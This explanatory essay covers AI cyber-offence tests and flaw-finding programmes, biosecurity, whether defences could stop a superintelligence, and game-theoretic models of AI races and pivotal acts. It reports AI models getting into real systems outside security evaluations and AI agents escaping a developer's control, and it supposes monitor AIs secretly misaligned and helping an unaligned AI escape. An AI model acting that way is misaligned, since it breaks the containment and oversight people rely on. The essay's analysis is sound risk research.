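In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built a much harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had deliberately left a way in for the models to find in the earlier tests, but it did not do so in Zero Energy.

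The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The work took five months, and AISI expected the test to remain difficult for some time. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
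|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest run. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do before in its simulated networks.

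Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes important limits of the test. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such tasks. The network had automatic defences but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no passwords, so they began much like an attacker who already had a foothold.

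The results show that a network can follow much of the standard security advice and still have weaknesses that an AI will find for less than $200. An attacker could try a hundred similar networks for about $17,000. The results don't show that the models could break into a real company from outside or stay there unnoticed.

A company could also pay the $168 itself and learn about its weaknesses before an attacker does. AISI staff did something similar when they spent two weeks using several models to search a test version of their own research platform for weaknesses. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

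OpenAI tightened the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing it, and offers a less restricted version to approved security experts. Nobody can enforce such restrictions on an open-weight model. If open-weight models still trail by the lag that AISI estimated in July, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra in hacking between about March and June 2027.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to give defenders a head start. About 50 partners began searching their software with Mythos in early April and had found more than 10,000 flaws by June, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the project had verified at least 129,000 by October.

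The number of repairs is much harder to establish. Anthropic keeps a public record of the flaws it reports to open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. The security company VulnCheck examined this record in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In early November the record contained 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, the record had grown by nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Another 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

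VulnCheck also complained that volunteers have to do much of the checking. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from one of Anthropic's scanning tools.

Patrick Cornelißen (2026), in a German analysis in *Glasswing*, accepts part of this criticism but argues that Anthropic's figures don't support all of it. The public record covers only open-source software, so it wouldn't include a flaw that Microsoft or Cisco found and quietly repaired in its own products. The 217 fixes therefore cover only part of the project, and outsiders can't calculate how many of the 129,000 flaws its partners have repaired.

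Large organisations can evidently repair flaws quickly, as Anthropic did during its November slowdown. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, repaired over a thousand flaws in one month, according to the head of the NCSC, quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). A small project run by volunteers can't do this. Even after a project publishes a repair, every hospital and water company that uses the software still has to install it.

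In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than a hundred other companies warned that such organisations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). These companies know the technology well, but many also sell security products.

Defenders also can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, Dave Chismon of the NCSC said in September, as reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker whose AI makes a mistake can try again or try another target, but a hospital may have to cancel operations if its AI makes a mistake while changing its network. The hospital therefore has good reason to have people approve each change, which takes time.

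In early November, experts had not seen a rise in attacks to match the rise in discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September. Martin (2026) adds in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers used cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones, and mainly gained speed, scale and persistence.

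This fits the version of the model in which defenders repair only some of what they find. Attackers don't yet need an AI that does original research, because so many organisations have left old flaws open. That is discouraging, but ordinary precautions would stop most of these attacks. Security may improve at well-run organisations even as it gets worse at badly run ones.

### A head start in cryptography

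Some repairs take years even when everybody knows how to make them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One considerably weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both safely.

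The next discovery was more serious. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The newer post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers, are not affected because they rely on different mathematics.

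The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December the government urged organisations to switch to the newer standards as soon as possible. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) supported this on behalf of eight large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. The announcement three days later named no algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and restricted internal access to the findings.

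So defenders learned that they should replace their cryptography, while attackers didn't learn how to break it. This differs from the usual practice of publishing software flaws. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing these flaws generally helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and publication prompts programmers to fix them. An army, by contrast, gains little by publishing a map of its minefields. Secrecy makes more sense for the cryptographic weaknesses than for ordinary flaws because nobody can replace the cryptography used across the internet in a week.

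Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several more years to switch from the older public-key methods, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with the most important systems done earlier. Both are rich companies with excellent engineers and advance knowledge of the problem, so others will probably need much longer. In 2024 NIST proposed allowing the older methods through 2035. Switching also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already copied and stored to decrypt later.

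It is unclear how long the head start will last. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that others could soon do the same. The announcement may help rivals, since they now know there is something to find. But people would have had little reason to hurry if the companies had kept quiet, and the companies point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research.

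The case is good evidence that a careful leader can give defenders time, but it also shows how much then depends on that leader. Two companies and one government decided what everybody else should know, and the government's own codebreakers could presumably exploit the weaknesses too.

### When the outbreak is faster than the vaccine

Defence looks harder in biology than in computer security, because defenders can't repair people's bodies with a software update. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage, and that AI may increase it. One possible reason, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, is that even a very capable AI may not easily find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker AI helped to design. If so, a lead of several months would help defenders much less than in computer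 security, where they can use the better model to find flaws before attackers do.

Testing and manufacturing the Covid vaccines took much longer than designing them. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and researchers at Moderna and the US government had designed a vaccine within days. The first volunteer received it in March, but no Western regulator authorised a Covid vaccine until December. An AI that designs vaccines faster would therefore save little time unless it also helped people run trials and build factories.

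Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted the goal of having a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even this may be too slow on its own. Suppose health officials discover an outbreak when 100 people have caught it, and the number doubles every week. After 100 days, about two million people will have caught it. If they discover it two weeks earlier, the figure falls to about 500,000. If instead air filters, masks and tests lengthen the doubling time to three weeks, it falls to about 2,700.

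In this example, slowing the spread does far more good than detecting the outbreak a little earlier. It also works before anybody knows what the disease is, and filters already in buildings work without anyone having to respond to the attack. This supports Vitalik Buterin's emphasis on clean air, but such measures have to be in place beforehand, and most buildings don't have them.

Attackers face obstacles too. Advice from an AI doesn't replace practical skill, materials or a laboratory. Biological weapons can also easily harm the people who release them, which gives most states and criminals a good reason not to use them. That risk wouldn't deter an AI, which can't catch a disease, or a group that wants to kill everyone.

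In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) asks whether people will discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He points out that whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on existing defences, since a virus that would devastate one population may not harm one that is immune. But he thinks some recipes may be extremely difficult to defend against in any circumstances, and that the only protection would be to avoid developing the technologies that lead to them. Such recipes would be black balls in Bostrom's sense.

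### Tools that work for both sides

Attackers can use defensive tools too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI for finding software flaws can help attackers find and exploit them. Attackers have already misused a related kind of tool. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November used software originally designed for red teaming, in which security experts test a system by attacking it with its owner's permission.

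During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems outside the tests. In most cases they used basic methods, such as using exposed passwords.

Unlike the air filters that Buterin recommends, an AI that finds software flaws helps whoever is quicker to act on them. This favours defenders only if they can make repairs quickly or get the tool first. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore restrict access to their strongest hacking models. These restrictions conflict with d/acc's aim of decentralisation, because the companies decide who deserves protection. A volunteer who maintains important software may have to wait longer for access than a large corporation.

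Defence can also speed up AI progress. To find flaws before attackers do, defenders need a model at least as good as the attackers' next one, so somebody has to keep building stronger models. Defensive work also brings the leading AI companies customers and gives governments a reason to support them. AIs that can search millions of lines of code on their own are likely to be useful for AI research too. Air filters and the switch to new cryptography have none of these effects, which is a reason to spend more on defences that don't require the most capable AI.

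### Could any defence hold against a superintelligence?

Yudkowsky and Soares think the only reliable defence against an unaligned superintelligence is to make sure nobody builds one. A superintelligence could look for weaknesses its opponents had never thought of, so fixing the known ones might not help much.

Nielsen explains why this is hard to argue about in detail. If a person can describe exactly how a superintelligence would defeat us, finding that method didn't require superhuman intelligence. Defenders therefore can't write a complete list of what they have to stop. His example is William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, who knew a great deal about explosives and was certain the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy was wrong because the bomb depended on physics that had been unknown a few decades earlier.

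The results from Zero Energy illustrate how quickly an advantage can become overwhelming. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, while GPT-6.2 Astra, released four months later, succeeded every time. A defender whose AI is one generation behind might be badly outmatched, but the test included no defending AIs, so it can't show how much they would help.

The best reply is that, if progress is gradual, many slightly weaker AIs will already be doing the defensive jobs that Karnofsky and Christiano described by the time an unaligned superintelligence arrives. As Christiano's assumption suggests, they could have far more computing power and money than it does. They could also act openly, with the help of governments, while it had to hide. They might be able to stop it without being as clever, just as a police force can catch a criminal who is more intelligent than any of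 its officers.

This reply is plausible, but it requires that the defending AIs are aligned and don't all fail together. Suppose three AIs from different companies watch for an escape, and each has a 20% chance of being secretly misaligned. A misaligned one might help an unaligned AI escape. If these chances are independent, all three are misaligned in 0.8% of cases. If the companies used the same methods and the AIs share the same flaw, the figure is 20%.

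Keeping up also requires that no developer gets too far ahead of the defenders. An AI that improves itself in secret for a year could face defenders that are a year out of date. Defending AIs would also need permission to act quickly, which people may be reluctant to grant for the same reasons hospitals don't let an AI change their networks without approval.

Defences make the most difference against criminals, small groups and AIs that are not much more capable than their opponents. They could also delay a superintelligence or force it to take risks that reveal it. But nobody has shown that they would stop one, and the most hopeful argument that they would do so assumes several developers have already solved alignment.

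## Does the aim of being first make the race more dangerous?

A plan to build AGI first can do harm long before anyone carries it out, because rivals who hear of it may cut their safety work to keep up. Andrew Critch made this charge against pivotal acts, but it applies to any plan that depends on staying ahead. Mathematical models can't establish whether the charge is true, but they can help show when the harm would outweigh the benefit. The histories of nuclear weapons and AI companies provide some evidence.

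### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

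A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choices. The result depends on what the teams know about each other.

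| What each team knows | Its level of safety | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the leader, where Δ is its lead | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) |

These formulas hold while µ is small. Once µ is large enough for a team to choose complete safety, its safety level stays at 1 and the chance of a disaster follows a different formula.

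Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, and µ and e both equal 1. If both teams are completely safe, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected value rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team then has the same reason to lower its safety.

The two teams stop cutting safety when both reach a level of 0.5. If one team then cut its level to 0.4, its chance of winning would again rise to 59.5%, but its expected value would fall from 0.25 to 0.24. The race therefore ends with a 50% chance of disaster, and each team's expected value is half what it would have been if both had stayed safe.

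The next table keeps µ at 1 and varies the rest.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, but they can make it less likely when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ (the importance of skill) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others.

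More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind risks losing if it is careful. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Testing firms now publish rankings of the leading models, so the race of 2026 looks more like the last column.

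A plan to shut down rivals would change the number for enmity. If two teams in the first column learn that the winner will close the loser down, and their enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the risk rises from zero to 50%. This is essentially Critch's argument in mathematical form.

People who want a careful developer to stay ahead can also find support in the model. When everyone's capability is known, the second team can overtake the leader only by being less safe by the full amount of the lead. This isn't worthwhile for the second team if the leader's safety is no higher than the lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), where enmity is how much the second team minds losing. A longer lead therefore allows more safety, but greater enmity reduces the benefit. A lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8 when enmity is 0.5, and only 0.4 when enmity is 1. A country that frightens its rivals while building a lead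 may therefore gain little safety from that lead.

The model caps enmity at 1, since a higher value would mean preferring a disaster to a rival's victory. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere and said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Compton's enmity was therefore below 1 even against Nazi Germany, whereas the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies a value above the model's limit.

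The model assumes that all teams are equally hostile and draw their capabilities from the same range, that precautions always slow a team down, and that only the winner's safety counts. These assumptions may not hold. If a safe method were as fast as a dangerous one, for example, no team would have a reason to cut corners. The percentages in the table are therefore not forecasts, and the model is more useful for showing which changes make a race worse.

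### A disaster that everyone shares

Tan argues that even the prospect of a severe disaster might not frighten everyone into slowing down. In Tan's model, two players can each deploy an AGI worth V at a cost of I. With probability π the AGI is aligned. Otherwise it causes a disaster in which each player loses D, no matter which of them deployed it. The player who goes second gets a share S of the benefits.

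- Going first is worth (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- Going second is worth SπV − (1 − π)D.

The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose that deploying an AGI costs 10, a disaster causes a loss of 100, the AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned and the winner takes everything. A player then prefers to go first if the AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deploying it has a positive expected value only if it is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If the AGI is worth 25, for example, going first has an expected value of −10 and going second −20, so each player races to deploy despite expecting a loss. If a disaster would instead cause a loss of 200, the region gets larger, because its upper limit rises to 62.5 while its lower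 limit stays at 12.5.

The weakness in the player's comparison is that it leaves out the case where neither player deploys the AGI. Both would then get 0, which is better than −10 or −20. Tan omits this case because the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival will go ahead if you don't. Tan therefore assumes that others will build dangerous AI anyway and works out what follows, so the model doesn't support that claim. Tan contrasts it with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins. In that study, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first.

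Tan also examines benevolent pre-emption, in which a player races because it believes its rivals would be less safe. This belief adds D × (π_self − π_rival) to the advantage of going first, an amount Tan calls the "saviour premium". In the same example, a player who thinks its own AGI is 80% likely to be aligned and its rival's 75% will go first once the AGI is worth 6.25, half the previous figure. If it puts the rival's chance at 60%, the premium is 20, which is more than the cost of deploying, so the player would deploy even a worthless AGI to keep the rival from going first.

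The people most afraid of a disaster can have the strongest reason to hurry. If they really are safer than their rival, and the rival would go ahead anyway, their haste may do some good. But each side can believe it is the safer one, and at most one of them is right.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited accident that shows how dangerous AI is, would have little effect on the race and might speed it up. The events of 2026 only partly fit this conclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic kept competing after AI agents escaped from OpenAI's control, but both slowed part of their training, which suggests that a shared danger has some influence on competitors.

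Sharing the prize helps more in this model than fear does. In the example, if the loser gets a 40% share, the point at which a player rushes to go first rises from 12.5 to 62.5, which is also the point at which deploying the AGI becomes worthwhile for the two players together. This is a good argument for offers like the ones Dario Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed, in which the democracies would share the benefits of AI with their rivals. But the rivals would have to believe the offer before the race was decided, since the winner could break its promise afterwards.

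### When a state would rather pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reached a more hopeful result by allowing restraint to reduce the danger. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it completely safe. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing slows a state down, so a rival that races is more likely to beat it. The model measures the harm from a catastrophe, C, relative to the benefit of winning safely, which it sets at 1.

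When two equally capable states compete, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give two thresholds for C. Below 1.6, each state races whatever its rival does, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever its rival does, which they call Safe Harmony. In between, each state wants to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on trust.

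| Conditions, with two equal states | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | C ≥ 1.6 | C ≥ 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage 30% smaller | C ≥ 0.8 | C ≥ 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | C ≥ 0.8 | C ≥ 2.2 |

A fourth outcome, Subversion, can occur only if one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both behaved alike. Once C reaches about 1, the leader will pause whatever the follower does, but the follower keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7. Between these values the leader pauses and the follower sprints, which raises the follower's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. People who say that America shouldn't stop alone fear this outcome.

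The size of the disaster matters in Roussel and colleagues' model but cancels out in Tan's, because the two models make different assumptions about what holding back achieves. In Tan's model, the rival deploys an equally dangerous AGI anyway. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses and still wins removes the danger, and two states that both pause remove it completely. This is probably too generous, since nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe even with unlimited time. A pause that slowed a state down as much but removed less risk would be harder to justify. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

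Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons against it. People who want America to race assume that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But if both assumptions are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. Losing control of an AI that could defeat any army would also be catastrophic. If its operators kept control, they would have the same advantage over the rest of their own country, which could end the democracy they meant to protect.

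A country has to get past all three dangers to win anything. If it had an 80% chance of getting past each one, it would have only about a 50% chance of getting past all three.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that a project with such large data centres and so many researchers could be kept secret to avoid a war. A rival that didn't understand what was at stake wouldn't attack, but it wouldn't be racing either. A rival that thought it could still win might not attack, but it would think so only if the race were close, which would leave no time for safety. If the rival's spies can steal the technology, the lead disappears, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to use force.

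This argument is strong against a race for total superiority but much weaker against a country that wants only a modest lead, because such a lead would not threaten anyone's survival.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. With these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the race would still be a trust dilemma, but the threshold would rise to 50%. So a government can't work out how much trust it needs just from knowing which kind of dilemma it faces.

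Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, started from a prisoner's dilemma and changed the figures in two steps.

| Outcome for one side | As supporters of racing see it | After both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other side races | 0 | 0 |

They lowered the value of a mutual race because of its dangers. For example, if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it, and safety tests are useful only if someone can stop when a test goes badly. They also lowered the value of racing alone, because rivals could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres, and because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone.

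They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking this is true, since a side that expects the other to hold back now gains nothing by racing. But in this table racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other side races, so the table alone gives no reason to hold back.

Their better argument is that each side influences what the other does. Suppose China would race with 90% probability if America raced. By the figures in the table, America should then hold back if doing so would lower that probability to below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, because they don't think any real rival is certain to do so.

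All these models also assume that the winner gains a great deal. Astral Codex Ten points out that no country changed the balance of power by getting electricity or cars first, because every rich country soon had them. Nuclear weapons were different, since a country either had the bomb or didn't. AI would resemble the bomb if it could improve itself enormously within days. Winning the race would then matter most, but the winner would also be most likely to lose control, because nobody would have time to correct the AI's mistakes.

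### The least cautious developer decides

In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action alone, and each decides in good faith whether it would do more good than harm, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, because the others can't undo the action by declining to take it.

Suppose ten developers have each built an AGI that is too dangerous to use, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one of them switches its AGI on is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If they had agreed to go ahead only when at least six thought it safe, the chance would be about one in 7,000. Real developers read the same research and might well make the same mistake, so such an agreement would help less than these figures suggest.

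The curse also applies to people who want to prevent a disaster. If five careful, well-meaning groups could each attempt a pivotal act, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly trusting its own AI, the chance of at least one misguided attempt would be 41%. Rendall and colleagues cite a survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries in 2020, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects could afford to train a leading model today, but a handful is enough for the problem to arise.

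The unilateralist's curse is easier to escape than a race between enemies, because the people involved want the same thing. A careful developer can ask others to check its reasoning and treat their doubts as evidence. But anyone planning to surprise their rivals needs secrecy, which makes this very difficult.

### How often would the plan have to work?

In the earlier example, one perfectly safe project and nine rivals with a 5% risk each give a total risk of 37%. Suppose that the safe project plans to shut the others down, and that fear of this doubles the risk from each rival to 10%. The total rises to 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. If a successful shutdown removes all of this risk, the plan has to succeed about 40% of the time just to bring the total back to 37%.

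This calculation treats the act itself as harmless. If attempting it carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, perhaps because the AI turns out to be misaligned, the act has to succeed about half the time.

| Risk from each rival that fears the plan | Success rate needed if the act is safe | Success rate needed if the act has a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no reaction) | 0% | 19% |
| 7% | 23% | 37% |
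| 10% | 40% | 51% |
| 15% | 52% | 61% |

Breaking even is a low standard, because the safe project could use its success differently. If it shared its methods and halved the risk from each rival, the total risk would be 20%. If the project had instead doubled the risk from each rival, even a perfectly safe act would have to succeed two times out of three to do better than that.

Few plans for a pivotal act look this reliable. The developer has to build an aligned AGI before anyone else, carry out the act in time, and overcome the resistance of everyone who doesn't want to be stopped. If it has a 70% chance of managing each step, its chance of managing all three is only 34%. But the rivals' fear doesn't depend on the developer making any progress.

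But the charge fails if the rivals hardly react. Companies already hurry for money and prestige. If each of the nine rivals runs a 10% risk for those reasons, the plan adds nothing to the danger, and even a one-in-ten chance of success lowers the total risk from 61% to 55%. So the charge depends on how much of the hurry comes from fear of what a rival would do after winning.

### Races against rivals who weren't racing

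Haydn Belfield argues in *Are you really in a race?* that well-meaning experts twice hurried the development of nuclear weapons, in the 1940s and 1950s, because they feared they were in a race for survival against a totalitarian enemy, and that they were mistaken both times.

The physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and on 2 August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt. Roosevelt approved serious funding only in October 1941. In June 1942, Germany decided for practical reasons not to attempt a full-scale bomb project. The Americans did most of their work on the bomb after Germany had dropped out of the race.

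By late 1944 some Manhattan Project scientists could see that Germany had given up on building an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, then asked to leave, since the threat of a German bomb had been his only reason for being there. He seems to have been the only scientist to resign for this reason, and officials pressed him to keep it secret.

In the late 1950s Daniel Ellsberg and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, believed the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States. America began a crash programme to close this "missile gap". Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 against a large build-up. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that they had only a handful of these missiles, but the United States still went on to deploy about a thousand of its own.

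Szilard had good reason to worry in 1939, because German scientists had discovered nuclear fission the year before and a Nazi bomb would have been a catastrophe. Starting the American bomb project was therefore defensible, but failing to reconsider it once the threat of a Nazi bomb had gone is much harder to defend. By then thousands of people's jobs and reputations depended on the project, and its leaders had found other uses for the bomb.

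Better intelligence might have prevented both of these cases. This doesn't contradict the finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the teams in that model all know they are in a race and are unsure only about who is ahead, whereas Szilard and Ellsberg were wrong about whether the other side was trying. Learning that a rival isn't racing can be useful even though learning that it is only just behind can be harmful.

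AI fits the comparison only in part. Companies are clearly competing to build better models, and Chinese developers are only months behind. It is much less clear that China's government is racing to build a superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the strict controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks American actors constructed and promoted almost the whole story of a race to superintelligence. The United States doesn't consistently behave like a country in a race for survival either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

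The absence of public evidence is not very reassuring, because a government would hide such a project if it could. Still, both nuclear cases suggest that a country should keep checking what its rival is really doing. If America sprints when China isn't sprinting, it may well prompt China to start.

### Did warnings about AI start this race?

People worried early on that warning about AI could encourage others to build it. The LessWrong post *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* asks whether anyone should publicise the danger of an arms race, since governments might take the idea seriously and begin one sooner. Before the post was published, two people were asked privately whether publishing it was wise. One reader commented that nobody can warn of AI's dangers without also advertising its power.

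The post quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the risks of superhuman AI with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the American government wouldn't try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Their response is a small piece of evidence that people can hear why AI might be dangerous and still see a reason not to stop.

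Founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic cited the danger of AI, or of AI in the wrong hands, as a reason for building it. Tan adds Elon Musk's xAI, which Musk presented as a corrective to misaligned competitors, bringing the total to at least four of the companies at or near the front.

Founders who make these statements about safety may be trying to attract staff or reassure regulators. OpenAI's early emails are better evidence of motive, because the founders wrote them to each other and released them only years later, during a lawsuit. Even so, people can have several motives, and the chance to become rich or famous can lead them to build AI without any argument about extinction.

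The main defence is that the race would have happened anyway. Deep learning began to produce striking results in about 2012, thanks to faster chips, more data and researchers who mostly weren't thinking about superintelligence. Google and Facebook had their own money and research groups, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Once these models could write programs, enormous investment was probably inevitable.

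This is a convincing argument that there would have been a race without OpenAI, but a less convincing one that it would have started as soon. OpenAI bet earlier and more heavily than its competitors on making language models larger, and its release of ChatGPT set off a rush of investment across the industry. Without OpenAI, others might have taken the same path a few years later. If an extra year or two is as valuable for safety as Amodei and many of his critics believe, bringing AGI forward by that much would do serious harm, even if someone else would eventually have built it.

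Some kinds of evidence could help to separate the two explanations.

- *Private records.* Emails and board minutes show what people said when they approved money for AI. If they mostly discussed profits, arguments about danger probably made little difference.
- *Timing.* Spending that rose after a company released an impressive product suggests a commercial race. Spending that rose after a warning, or after a rival announced its plans, would support the charge.
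- *Developers who never accepted the warnings.* If they pursued AGI just as early and just as hard, the warnings weren't necessary.
- *Independent discoveries.* If several groups reached the same results separately within months, removing one of them would have caused only a short delay.

The evidence so far points in both directions. The rush after ChatGPT fits the commercial explanation, but ChatGPT came from a company founded partly out of fear of Google. Chinese developers have stayed close behind the leaders without any obvious inspiration from Yudkowsky, but they may have relied on the leaders' published work or trained their models on the leaders' outputs. Their progress therefore doesn't show that they would have got as far alone.

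It seems fairly likely that arguments about AI risk helped create several of the leading AI companies and so brought powerful AI forward. There is much weaker evidence that anyone hurried for fear of a pivotal act, since OpenAI's founders were afraid of Google rather than MIRI.

### Does defensive acceleration avoid the charge?

Better defences can make a race less dangerous, because a country that can protect itself against whatever its rival builds is harmed less if the rival wins. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this lowers enmity. When five teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, the risk of disaster is 80% if enmity is 1 and 60% if it is 0.5. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, good defences reduce the winner's advantage, so two equal states are willing to pause together at a lower level of danger.

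Defences against the catastrophe itself can instead make a race more likely, because a state that expects to survive a failed AI has less reason to avoid one. If two equal states rate the harm from a catastrophe at 2, they may both pause, provided that they trust each other. If better defences reduce that harm to 1, both will race. The world might still be safer because each failure would do less damage, but there would be more failures.

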